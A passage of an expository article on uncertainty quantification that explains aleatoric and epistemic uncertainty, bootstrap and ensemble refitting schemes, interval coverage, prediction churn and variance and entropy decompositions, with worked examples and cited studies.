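# Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty with refitted ensembles, and the limits of bootstrap intervals on coefficients

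## Noise, model uncertainty and the intervals that report them

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of statistics and machine learning that deals with how far off a model may be. A model here is a rule that turns inputs into a predicted outcome. An analyst fits it by adjusting the numbers inside it until its predictions match a set of recorded cases, the training data, as closely as possible. The predictions can still be wrong for two different reasons. Outcomes may vary even when the inputs are identical, or the data and the training run may have determined the rule poorly. One way to tell these apart is to fit the model many times, on different random portions or redraws of the data, and compare the fitted models. The repeated fits also give a range of plausible values for a single number inside the model, such as the yearly effect of age on kidney function.

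### Why a prediction misses

A commuter wants to predict how long the bus to work will take, given the departure time, and has recorded twenty past rides. Even somebody who knew the exact average duration for every departure time would be off by a few minutes on most mornings, because traffic lights, passengers and parked vans differ from ride to ride. This leftover variation is called aleatoric uncertainty, or noise. The commuter also doesn't know the true averages, and can estimate them only roughly from twenty rides, and hardly at all for an hour with one recorded ride. Uncertainty about the relation itself, here between departure time and duration, is called epistemic uncertainty.

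A probability alone does not show whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each answer a probability of 50% in both cases, but only the uncertainty about the word can be removed, by looking it up in a dictionary.

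More recorded rides shrink the commuter's epistemic uncertainty, and so can a more suitable model or better training, but none of these reduces the noise. Knowing more about each ride can reduce it. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, points out that measuring additional features can make some of the apparently irreducible variation predictable. For the bus, rainfall might be such a feature.

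Epistemic uncertainty has several sources, and refitting exposes some of them better than others. One source is training-sample variability. If the commuter had started the diary a month later, the twenty rides would have been different, and so would the fitted curve. Another source is training randomness, which appears even when the data stay the same. A neural network starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, so two runs on the same twenty rides produce different curves. An ordinary straight-line fit has no training randomness, since the same data always give the same line.

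Another source of error is bias, which means that the model is wrong on average over all the training sets and random seeds it might have had. If travel times rise until about half past eight and then fall, a straight line cannot follow the hump, however many rides it is fitted to. Flexible models can be biased too. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, stress that regularisation (the penalties and other constraints that stop a model from fitting noise) pulls predictions away from the truth even when the model could represent it. Bias is a problem for refitted ensembles because the refits share it. Twenty straight lines fitted to twenty diaries all miss the hump in the same place, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

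Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, use much the same division. They add a further source of epistemic uncertainty, which arises when a model is used under conditions its training data did not represent, such as when a bus model trained before the roadworks is used after they begin.

### Refitting and the bootstrap

The simplest bus model is a line, in which predicted duration equals *a* plus *b* times the number of minutes after seven o'clock. Fitting the model means choosing the coefficients *a* and *b*, usually to minimize the sum of squared errors on the recorded rides. In many sciences, people care more about the coefficient than about any prediction. Efron and Hastie, in *Computer Age Statistical Inference*, fit a line to a score of kidney function against age. The line falls from 1.29 at age 20 to −3.43 at age 80, so the coefficient on age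 is about −0.079 per year.

How much would that slope change with other volunteers? The direct way to find out would be to recruit a new group of the same size again and again, fit the line each time and look at the slopes. Hardly anybody can afford this. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed letting the sample stand in for the population. The procedure has few steps:

1. Give each of the *n* observations in the sample the same probability, 1/*n*.
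2. Draw *n* observations from this artificial population with replacement. Some turn up two or three times, others not at all. (Without replacement the draw would just return the original data.)
3. Compute the quantity of interest again on this bootstrap resample. For the bus this means drawing whole rides, each departure time together with its duration, and refitting the line.
4. Repeat many times, and take the spread of the results as an estimate of the spread that new samples from the real population would have caused.

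One of Efron's early checks used the bootstrap to estimate the average scaled distance between the median of 13 random numbers and the true median. The correct value was 0.95. Over 200 simulated samples, the bootstrap estimates averaged 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.31, so the estimate from any one sample could be much too high or too low.

In *Second Thoughts on the Bootstrap*, Efron (2003) described the bootstrap as a plug-in principle, in which the only step of inference is replacing the unknown population with an estimate of it and the rest is computation. Efron thought this replacement could be trusted "pretty far", but gave a case where it went wrong. A model with 444 coefficients, fitted to mutation data from 1,391 HIV genomes, produced a cluster of test statistics whose width Efron estimated at 1.20. Of 50 bootstrap repetitions, 43 gave a larger width, and the average was 1.37.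 The original statistics already contained sampling error, and resampling added more. Efron was not certain that there were no other such failures, especially in models with a great many parameters, and neural networks usually have many.

An ensemble is a set of models fitted for the same task, and each model in it is a member. The meaning of the spread among members depends on what the analyst allowed to vary. If every member gets its own bootstrap resample, or its own random split of the data into a fitting part and a held-out part, the spread includes training-sample variability. In a deep ensemble, a popular method for neural networks, all members train on the same full data set and differ only in the random seed. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, point out that the spread among these members therefore cannot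 show how much the fit depends on the particular sample.

### Three intervals and their coverage

Analysts usually report uncertainty as an interval, which is hard to interpret without knowing its target, the quantity it should contain. The target of an interval for a coefficient is a parameter of the model, such as the kidney slope. The target of a confidence interval for the average outcome at an input is the true average there, such as the mean trip duration of all buses leaving at eight. The target of a prediction interval is one new outcome, such as the duration of tomorrow's eight o'clock trip.

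Suppose the commuter has recorded a hundred rides, all leaving at eight, with an average of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of 5. Averages of a hundred such rides vary from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 5/√100, or half a minute, so a 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from about 29 to 31 minutes. A 95% prediction interval for tomorrow's ride runs from about 20 to 40 minutes, if durations follow a bell curve. With ten thousand rides, the confidence interval narrows to about 29.9 to 30.1, while the prediction interval barely changes. A planner comparing the average durations of two routes needs the confidence interval, while a commuter with a train to catch needs the prediction interval.

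The interval for a coefficient is also easy to confuse with the interval for an average, because a line's average at any input is a combination of its coefficients. In the kidney data the slope has one standard error (the estimated standard deviation of an estimate across samples), but the standard error of the fitted average changes with age. Efron and Hastie give 0.15 at age 40 and 0.42 at age 80. At age 60 the fitted score is −1.86 with a standard error of 0.26, so two standard errors either way give −2.38 to −1.34. That range is for the average score at age 60. A prediction interval for one person would have to be wider, because individual scores scatter around the average. Efron and Hastie add that the 95% confidence level of such a range depends on the straight line being the right model, which is the problem of bias again.

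Coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which an interval contains its target. For a neural network, Sluijterman and colleagues take repeating the experiment to mean sampling new data, training the network again and building the interval again. The 95% is therefore a claim about the procedure, that intervals made this way contain the true average 95 times in 100. The commuter's own interval of 29 to 31 minutes either contains it or does not. By this definition, an analyst who keeps one trained network and redraws only the test cases is repeating a different experiment, generally with a different target.

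An interval can be badly placed even when its overall coverage is good. Efron's 2003 example is a correlation of 0.562 computed from 15 pairs of numbers. The exact 90% interval is 0.155 to 0.790. The standard interval, the estimate plus or minus a multiple of the standard error, is 0.271 to 0.830, which is much too short on the left and too long on the right. These errors partly cancel, so a simulation that counted only total misses might not reveal them. An interval from bootstrap theory, 0.188 to 0.775, is closer but a little short at both ends.

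Averaging over inputs can mislead in the same way. A prediction interval of plus or minus ten minutes might cover 95% of all bus rides while covering nearly all rides at noon but only 80% at rush hour.

### Two meanings of "data uncertainty"

Papers in this field use "data uncertainty" for two different things, and confusing them can lead a reader to interpret a result backwards. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) uses it to mean noise in the lecture notes in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, as do Haußmann and colleagues. Jiménez and colleagues use it to mean training-sample variability, which they classify as epistemic uncertainty. Their abstract also describes aleatoric uncertainty as "data-related", so both senses occur in one paper.

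Variation across training splits is sometimes called aleatoric. When different random splits of a data set give a recommender system different scores, *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation* (Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz, 2023) counts the variance from retraining on different samples as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, because it treats the arrival of users as an inherently random process. The paper adds that its main argument would still hold if this variance were classified differently. Older terminology also encourages this label. "Statistical uncertainty" is a common synonym for aleatoric uncertainty, and *Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the field, observes that most of the literature ties aleatoric uncertainty to what one would see on repeating the same experiment many times. Drawing a new training set resembles repeating an experiment.

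The variation between models shrinks as the data grow, but the noise does not. With ten thousand rides in every training set, models fitted to different splits give almost the same prediction for eight o'clock, while the buses still differ by five minutes. Haußmann and colleagues make the same point about counting experiments in physics, where the error bar on an estimated event rate shrinks as the counts accumulate. People sometimes call that error bar both statistical and aleatoric, which Haußmann and colleagues consider incoherent because noise does not shrink with sample size. The bias-variance decomposition, which Ekstrand and colleagues cite for the variance they have in mind, also separates the two. It splits a model's expected squared error into noise, bias and the variance between models trained on different data sets. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper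 Scores for Classification* (2025) classifies that variance as epistemic and only the noise term as aleatoric.

Noise contributes to the spread among refits, which probably adds to the confusion. In the bus example, five minutes of variation between rides produced half a minute of variation between averages. The half minute is the uncertainty about the average, and it would shrink with a longer diary. An analyst who refits a model on a hundred splits and reports the standard deviation of the predictions has therefore measured only part of epistemic uncertainty, the variability due to the training sample, plus training randomness if the seed also changed.

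The noise has to be estimated separately. Either each member predicts a variance along with its prediction, or the analyst estimates the noise from the size of the errors on held-out data. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) uses predicted variances. Each network in its ensemble outputs an energy and a variance for an arrangement of atoms. The paper uses the average of these variances as the aleatoric part and the differences between the predicted energies as the epistemic part. It acknowledges that when the training energies are deterministic, there is no noise in the ordinary sense to learn, and the predicted variance reflects whatever the network fails to explain, whether because of too little data, a wrong model or poor optimisation. Held-out errors have the same defect, since they contain the model's own mistakes as well as the noise.

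The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the features and the model class. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap on one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. The second feature removes the noise, but the larger model is harder to fit and needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty rises. Some researchers, according to ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, define aleatoric uncertainty as the error that the best model in the chosen class would still make with unlimited data. Under that definition, the straight line's error at rush hour counts as aleatoric. It seems more useful to call it epistemic, because a curved model would remove it.

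More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which all the uncertainty about a prediction is epistemic, yet more data from the same source never reduces it, while a single observation from elsewhere removes it completely. Similarly, if a bus diary covers only weekdays, we would learn almost nothing about the Sunday timetable from ten thousand more weekday rides, but a lot from one Sunday ride. Young also proves that, depending on how the ensemble members train, the differences between them in such a case can shrink to zero or reflect only the scale of their random starting weights, while the actual uncertainty stays as large as before.

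## Choosing what each refitted model sees

Before refitting, the analyst has to choose whether to vary the random seed, the training data or both between ensemble members. Methods of varying the data differ in how many examples each member loses and how much computing they need.

### Ways to make members differ

The simplest way to build the ensemble is to refit the model on all the data and change only the random seed, as in a deep ensemble. The spread among members then reflects only training randomness.

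Bootstrap resamples expose training-sample variability, but each one leaves out some examples. In *n* draws with replacement, the chance that a particular example is never drawn is (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches 1/e, or 36.8%, as *n* grows. So a member trains on about 63.2% of the distinct examples, and copies make up the rest of the resample. A resample of the commuter's twenty rides contains about thirteen different rides, give or take one or two. *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025) uses a variant of the bootstrap that holds the number of distinct examples constant, to test whether variation in that number affects error estimates made from the left-out examples. Averaging the predictions of models fitted to bootstrap resamples is called bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, a name Leo Breiman introduced in 1996.

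Random fractional weights let each refitted model see every example. An ordinary bootstrap resample gives each example a weight equal to the number of times it was drawn, which can be 0. *Neural Bootstrapper* (Shin, Cho and colleagues, 2020) replaces these whole numbers with random positive fractions that add up to *n*, the number of examples. The fractions come from a Dirichlet distribution, which divides a fixed total at random. Both kinds of weight have an average of 1 and a variance of about 1, and Shin and colleagues note that they lead to the same theoretical properties. The fractional weights are still uneven, and about a tenth of the examples get a weight below 0.1. For a simple average, this unevenness reduces precision as much as throwing away half the data, just as it does in an ordinary resample.

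Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, use Dirichlet weights because they hypothesize that a neural network will capture the training data better when no example is missing. One drawback may be that a network flexible enough to fit every training example closely will also fit the ones with small weights, so reweighting changes it less than leaving examples out would.

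Random splits leave examples out without duplicating any. If each member trains on a random 80% of the data, any two members share on average 80% of their training examples. They resemble each other more than models fitted to separate samples would, so the analyst has to rescale their spread before using it to estimate variability across training samples. But the held-out part is always the same size. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) chooses subsets without replacement over bootstrap resamples partly for this reason and partly because they need less computing. Averaging models fitted to such subsets is called subbagging.

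Cross-validation is a more systematic version of random splitting. The analyst divides the data into, say, five equal parts, called folds, and fits five members, each on a different set of four folds. Every example is then held out exactly once. This works well for estimating average error, but it gives only one held-out prediction per example, which is too few to measure spread.

Finally, each member can be fitted to a separate part of the data. This is the only option here that resembles fitting models to separate samples, since the members share no examples. But with five members, the spread between them shows how much a model fitted to a fifth of the data varies, which is usually more than a model fitted to all of it would.

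For an ensemble of five, the schemes compare as follows. Training time is given as a multiple of one run on the full data, assuming it grows in proportion to the number of examples.

| Scheme | Distinct examples per member | Members that never trained on a given example | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 100% | 0 | 5 |
| Bootstrap resamples | 63.2% on average | 1.8 on average | 5 |
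| Dirichlet weights | 100%, unevenly weighted | 0 | 5 |
| Random 80% splits | 80% | 1 on average | 4 |
| Five folds | 80% | exactly 1 | 4 |
| Disjoint parts | 20% | 4 | 1 |

An analyst can combine new seeds with any of the other schemes, but this mixes the two sources of variation. To separate them, Jain and Bates train several seeds on each resample, which takes a lot of computation. For the image dataset CIFAR-10, they used 25 resamples with 25 seeds each, plus 25 networks on the full data, or 650 networks in all. For the much larger ImageNet, they had to limit themselves to ten of each.

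Shin and colleagues avoid the repeated training. They train one network once, with random weights multiplying the features that enter its last layer, then vary those weights to generate bootstrap-like predictions. Their method produced 100 sets of predictions in 1.9 seconds, while a rival method that repeats the whole forward computation took 112 seconds. In a curve-fitting simulation, the 95% bands from their method covered the true curve almost 95% of the time. However, the network is trained from only one set of starting weights, so the method cannot be used to measure how much a new seed would have changed it.

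### Carrying out the refits

Whatever the scheme, the order of the steps matters, because a choice made too early can affect all the members at once.

1. Decide what the independent unit is, such as a patient, an author or a week, and keep all the data from one unit together in every division that follows.
2. Set aside some units as a common test set, which no member trains on and which influences no choice.
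3. Split or resample the remaining units, once for each member.
4. Within each split, repeat everything that learns from data. This includes selecting features, tuning the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which training itself does not adjust) and early stopping, which ends training when the error on separate validation data no longer improves.
5. Give each member a new seed and record it.
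6. Save every member's individual predictions for the common test set and for its own held-out examples, along with a list of the examples it trained on.

People often skip the first step, because data files have one row per measurement and software splits rows. Suppose every patient has five scans, and a program puts each scan at random into a fitting part (80%) or a held-out part (20%). A held-out scan then has at least one companion from the same patient in the fitting part 99.8% of the time, and the model can do well on it by recognising the patient. This is called leakage, and it makes the held-out error too low. The spread among members is also too small, because nearly every patient contributes to every member. Bootstrapping individual scans causes the same problems. The remedy is to draw patients with replacement and include all the scans of each patient drawn.

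Exact duplicates are the extreme case, and bootstrap resampling creates them. If an analyst sets aside 20% of a resample's rows for early stopping, the chance that a given validation row has a copy in the other 80% is 1 − e^(−0.8), or about 55%. Training will then tend to run too long, because the network is trained on copies of more than half of the validation rows. Examples left out of the resample make better validation data, but using them this way means they are no longer untouched held-out examples for that member.

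Rides in the same week share roadworks and weather, so the commuter should also hold out whole weeks, or the latest weeks if the aim is to predict next month's rides. Place can matter too. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, predicted causes of death from interviews in which relatives described the person's final illness. They fitted their models to 6,115 deaths and tested them on 1,726 from Dar es Salaam, a site left out of the fitting.

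Tuning once and giving all members the same settings causes two problems. If the tuning used the full data, it also used examples that members later treat as held out, so their errors look too small. The spread also omits the variation that tuning would add, since a different sample might have led to a different learning rate or a larger network. Repeating the tuning for each of twenty members, with thirty trial settings each, takes 600 training runs. An analyst without enough compute for this can tune once on a separate portion of the data and state that the spread assumes fixed settings.

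Giving every network the same seed removes training randomness from the spread. This is reasonable if the analyst wants to isolate training-sample variability, but misleading if the result is meant to represent all the variation between training runs. A worse mistake is to reset the seed before every split, which makes all the "random" splits identical. Using only two or three seeds is hardly adequate either. *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* points out that with three seeds, chance can account even for the direction of a difference in stability measures.

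### From bagging to seeds in deep learning

Around 2015, there was no settled way of building ensembles of deep networks. GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier, had used bagging, while ensembles of other well-known networks simply repeated the training with new starting weights. Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015), in *Why M Heads are Better than One*, compared the two directly. In their seeds-only ensembles, all members trained on the full data. In their bagged ensembles, all members started from the same weights and trained on different bootstrap resamples. A third kind changed both. The accuracies, in percent, were these:

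| Task and network | Members | Single network | Seeds only | Bagging | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 4 | 77.06 | 80.72 | 78.40 | 78.95 |
| CIFAR-100, Network in Network | 4 | 60.19 | 66.51 | 62.11 | 61.73 |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 5 | 56.79 | 59.94 | 57.46 | 57.39 |
| ImageNet, Network in Network | 5 | 58.90 | 64.08 | 55.02 | 60.51 |

Ensembles that changed only the seed did best every time, by 1.8 to 9.1 points over the other two kinds. In the last row, bagging did worse than a single network, although Lee and colleagues write that all the ensembles improved on their base models. They attributed bagging's weaker results to the missing examples and tested this on CIFAR-10. Training on 31,500 distinct images, about 63% of the original set, lowered accuracy about as much as training on a bootstrap sample, so the repeated images did little harm.

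Resampling did not add useful variety either. Lee and colleagues also measured how often at least one ensemble member was right. On CIFAR-10 this was 89.89% for the seeds-only ensemble and 89.94% for the bagged one, and the bagged ensemble scored lower on the other three tasks.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, then made the seeds-only ensemble a standard tool for estimating uncertainty as well as raising accuracy. They recommended five members by default. The share of ImageNet images whose top-ranked label was wrong fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. They argued that bagging makes sense when the same data always give the same model, because the members would otherwise be identical. They argued that networks don't need resampling because they can reach different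 solutions from different starting points, and that it hurts them by leaving each with fewer distinct examples. They reported that bagging had worsened their results too, but gave no figures.

Most later work has repeated this advice. Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, tested ensembles on film reviews, two sets of small photographs and retinal images, and found that bagging lowered accuracy. They describe a trade-off in which more randomisation makes members more varied but individually weaker. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) still advises against bagging because each member sees fewer unique examples.

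One exception is *Uncertainty Quantification for Virtual Diagnostic of Particle Accelerators* (Convery, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which used data from 4,046 pulses of an electron beam to build networks that predict the beam's current profile. Bagging with 16 members gave the smallest error of any ensemble, though cross-validation folds did slightly better than bagging at small ensemble sizes. Seeds-only ensembles did worse than bagging, but it is hard to attribute this to resampling. The seeds-only networks drew their starting weights from a different distribution from the others. They also all used the same split into training and validation data, so none of them trained on the validation pulses, while in the fold ensemble every pulse helped to train most of the members.

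The evidence against bagging mainly concerns accuracy. An analyst who wants an ensemble of large networks to predict well should probably train every member on all the data. But learning how much the predictions depend on the sample requires members trained on different samples, however accurate the ensemble is.

### Predictions that change with the training sample

Two models can have nearly the same accuracy and still disagree about many individual cases. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measure this disagreement with cross-sample prediction churn, the share of test cases whose predicted class changes when the model is refitted to an independent sample from the same population. They had only one training set per task, so they substituted bootstrap resamples for new samples. On each of nine chemistry tasks, with 304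 to 4,658 training examples, they drew ten resamples, trained a small network on each with a new seed, and compared all 45 pairs of networks on the same test set.

The predicted class changed between two refits for 8.0% to 21.8% of test cases, depending on the task, while accuracy differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average. In the BACE data set, where the task is to predict whether a molecule blocks a particular enzyme, 16.1% of the 242 test molecules changed class. That is about 39 molecules, which a chemist choosing what to synthesise would notice. Accuracy differed by an average of only 1.8 points, or about four molecules, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancelled out.

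The rate also varied within a data set. In a task of predicting which molecules a certain liver enzyme breaks down, 25.1% of the rarer class changed, compared with 8.2% of the more common one.

When Prastalo and Jablonka cut the BACE training pool from 968 molecules to 200, churn rose only from 16.1% to 18.2%, and it varied irregularly at the sizes in between. This small difference makes it less likely that the churn is mostly an artefact of the bootstrap, whose resamples contain fewer distinct molecules than a new sample would.

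They then compared ways of making predictions steadier. Averaging five networks with different seeds, all trained on the same resample, changed churn by at most 0.6 percentage points on eight of the nine tasks and lowered it by 4.6 points on the ninth. Averaging five networks trained on five different resamples lowered churn by 40% to 54% on every task. If seeds had caused most of the churn, averaging over seeds should have removed much of it, so the sample seems to have mattered more here. Jain and Bates reached the opposite conclusion on different tasks, with a different measure.

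However, the comparison favours bagging. Each deep ensemble trains on a single resample containing about 63% of the training pool, while each bagged ensemble trains on five resamples that together contain about 99% of it. Two bagged ensembles therefore train on almost the same molecules. With enough members they would agree completely, even if training on a new pool would have changed their predictions. So the reduction of 40% to 54% probably overstates how much bagging would stabilise predictions across new training pools. The finding that bagging did not reduce accuracy also needs a caveat, because the baseline was a single network trained on one resample, whereas Lee and colleagues compared bagging with networks trained on all the training data.

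Edelhertz and colleagues used a stricter design. They altered the training set, either by leaving out some examples or by drawing a bootstrap resample, and then built a new ensemble from the altered set. For a decision tree, which predicts through a series of yes-or-no questions, bootstrap resampling changed 31.7% of predictions on average. Averaging 500 trees, each fitted to a random half of the data, lowered this to 12.5%, so resampling ensembles can steady predictions under this design too. But when they left out only one example, 0.2% of the single tree's predictions changed, compared with 1.3% of the ensemble's. A finite ensemble of random subsets adds its own random variation, which makes an already stable model less stable.

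Prastalo and Jablonka also propose training two networks together on different resamples, with a penalty for disagreeing. On the typical task, this lowered churn by a further 45% compared with bagging two networks, which takes about as much computing. The strength of the penalty had to be retuned for each kind of network. The value chosen on BACE lowered accuracy by 26 points on a network pretrained on photographs, while a value thirty times smaller did not. The penalty makes the method unsuitable for measuring uncertainty, since the two networks agree partly because they were trained to. Prastalo and Jablonka warn that a model can be stably wrong.

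Ordinary refits, without such a penalty, can at least help identify the fragile predictions. If a chemist trains one extra network on a second resample and reviews the 30% of predictions that look least stable, they catch 48% to 83% of the class changes seen across the ten refits, depending on the task.

The best subset size also depends on whether the analyst wants steadier predictions or a measure of how much they vary. In the cause-of-death data, Edelhertz and colleagues found that an ensemble of small neural networks was about as stable when each member trained on 95% of the data as when it trained on 50%. Training on 95% subsets may therefore keep most of the benefit of resampling without losing a third of the examples. But these subsets are a poor choice for measuring training-sample variability, because any two of them share about 95% of their examples. The differences due to the sample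 are then small and hard to distinguish from those due to the seed.

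## Computing the noise part and the disagreement part

After training, the analyst has several predictions for each new case and needs two numbers from them, one for the noise and one for how much the ensemble members disagree. If the outcome is a number, such as a trip duration, the usual method splits the variance of the combined prediction into these two parts. If the outcome is a class, such as whether a molecule blocks an enzyme, it splits the entropy instead.

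### Splitting a variance

Suppose each member outputs a mean and a variance for tomorrow's ride. To combine them, imagine picking one member at random and then drawing a duration from its distribution. Any variance equals the average of the squares minus the square of the average. If member *m* has mean μₘ and variance σₘ², its draws have an average square of σₘ² + μₘ². Over all members, therefore,

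total variance = average of (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ̄²

where μ̄ is the average of the members' means. Regrouping the terms gives

total variance = average of σₘ² + (average of μₘ² − μ̄²)

and the bracket is just the variance of the members' means. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, derive the split this way. They take the average variance as the aleatoric part and the variance of the means as the epistemic part.

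For example, five ensemble members might predict 10, 12, 11, 13 and 9 minutes for a short ride, with noise variances of 4, 5, 3, 4 and 4. The noise variances average 4. The predictions average 11 and deviate from it by −1, 1, 0, 2 and −2, so the squared deviations add up to 10. Dividing by five gives a disagreement of 2 and a total variance of 6, while dividing by four gives 2.5 and 6.5.

Dividing by five gives the exact variance if these five models are the only ones of interest. Dividing by four estimates the variance over all the refits the analyst might have run, which is usually the quantity of interest. Five models give only an imprecise estimate of it. If the means of the refits are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for their true variance runs from about 0.9 to 20.6.

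The disagreement of 2.5 doesn't include differences in the five members' noise variances, which range from 3 to 5. Two members that both predict 11 minutes would have a disagreement of zero, even if one had a variance of 1 and the other a variance of 7.

### Estimating the noise

One way to get the noise variances is to give each network a second output for the variance. The usual loss for training both outputs is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which for one ride of *y* minutes is

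½ ln σ² + (*y* − μ)² / (2σ²)

A variance that is too small inflates the second term, and one that is too large inflates the first. If the prediction for a ride is off by two minutes, the best variance for that ride is 4, the squared error. Over many similar rides, the predicted variance should settle near their average squared error.

Training with this loss can leave some regions badly fitted. Each case pulls on the predicted mean in proportion to its error divided by the predicted variance, σ². If a network fits a region badly, it learns a large variance there, which weakens the pull that would have improved the fit. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this problem and a remedy that multiplies each case's loss by a power of its predicted variance. In the common version, a case with a predicted variance of 100 pulls a tenth as hard as a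 case with the same error and a variance of 1, compared with a hundredth as hard under the original loss.

The other problem is memorisation. If a flexible network reproduces every training outcome exactly, the error is zero and the loss keeps falling as the variance shrinks, so the network learns to predict almost no noise. This is probably one reason the loss underestimates variances, which Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori mention as a known fault.

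Predicted variances are also unreliable away from the training data. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori trained networks on 1,000 points from a curve whose noise grew with the input, using inputs between 0 and 10, then tested them between 10 and 15. The ensemble's noise estimate stayed flat there, although the true noise kept growing. A single network's estimate did keep rising, but that may have been luck.

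Quantile models don't assume a bell curve. To predict the 95th percentile of trip duration, the loss adds 0.95 for every minute by which a ride exceeds the prediction and 0.05 for every minute by which it falls short. The prediction with the lowest average loss is the duration that 5% of rides exceed. Each ensemble member also predicts the 5th percentile, and the average width of the intervals between the two predictions measures the noise. For a bell curve, this width is 3.29 standard deviations, so a width of 6.6 minutes corresponds to a noise variance of about 4. *Uncertainty separation via ensemble quantile regression* (Ansari, Seidel and Babaei, 2025) argues that this loss also makes training easier, because it is less sensitive to the starting weights and the learning rate.

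The analyst can also estimate the noise from the sizes of the errors, or residuals, without extra outputs. Training residuals are too small for this, because the model has partly fitted the noise in those same outcomes. For a linear model of the right form with *p* coefficients and *n* cases, the average squared training residual is (1 − *p*/*n*) times the noise variance, while the average squared error on new outcomes at the same inputs is (1 + *p*/*n*) times it. With twenty rides, two coefficients and a noise variance of 25, these averages are 22.5 and 27.5. With ten coefficients, they are 12.5 and 37.5. Dividing the sum of squared training residuals by *n* − *p* instead of *n* corrects the estimate for a linear model, but there is no agreed number to use as *p* for a neural network.

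Squared held-out residuals overestimate the noise variance because, on average, they also include the variance between refits and any squared bias. If the five members' squared errors on held-out rides like this one average 6.5, subtracting the disagreement of 2.5 leaves 4 for the noise plus any squared bias. The subtraction works only if the disagreement includes every source of variation between refits. If the members differ only in their random seeds, the disagreement omits training-sample variability, which then ends up in the noise estimate.

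The split also depends on how much data each member trains on. Ansari and colleagues describe how each kind of uncertainty can end up in the estimate of the other. If members train on very small subsamples, each one fits the noise in its own subsample, so the members disagree even where the only uncertainty is noise. If a region has hardly any data, the noise output there can take almost any value.

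They demonstrated the second kind of leakage by predicting the position of a simulated robot arm's tip. The data had no noise, but they left out a range of angles for one joint, and the noise estimate rose in that gap. To fix this, they collected more data wherever either estimate was high, retrained and repeated. After four rounds the uncertainty had disappeared, so it had been epistemic. This is a convincing test, but it requires new data on demand, for example from a simulator.

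### Splitting an entropy

Entropy measures how unpredictable a class is. If the classes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests*, write out the split for a finite ensemble:

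- Total uncertainty is the entropy of the members' average probabilities.
- The noise part is the average of the members' own entropies.
- The disagreement part is the total minus the noise part.

The disagreement part is a mutual information. It measures how much less uncertain the outcome would be, on average, if we knew which member's probabilities were right.

Suppose every member of an ensemble gives a molecule a 0.5 probability of blocking the enzyme. The average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the disagreement is 0. Now suppose half the members give 0.1 and the other half give 0.9. The average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but each member's own entropy is only 0.47 bits, which leaves about 0.53 bits of disagreement. *JUCAL* draws a similar contrast between doctors who all find a case too uncertain to diagnose and doctors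 who give contradictory diagnoses.

A classifier needs no extra output for the noise because its probabilities already express it, but any error in them carries over to the noise part. Shaker and Hüllermeier applied the split to random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees fitted to bootstrap resamples. A tree computes its probabilities from the training cases in the same final group, or leaf, as the new case, with one imaginary case added for each class. A leaf with three positive cases and no negative ones gives a probability of 4/5, which has an entropy of 0.72 bits. The split counts all of this entropy as noise, although it arises only because the leaf has so few cases.

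*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) warns that entropy for continuous numerical outcomes has no lower or upper limit and depends on the units. A bell curve with a standard deviation of two minutes has an entropy of about 3.0 bits if the unit is a minute and −2.9 bits if it is an hour. Changing the unit shifts total and noise entropy by the same amount, so their difference stays the same. But that difference has no simple formula because the average of several bell curves is not a bell curve.

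### Objections to mutual information

The best-known criticism of mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty is *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022). It lists properties that such a measure should have and shows that mutual information lacks some of them.

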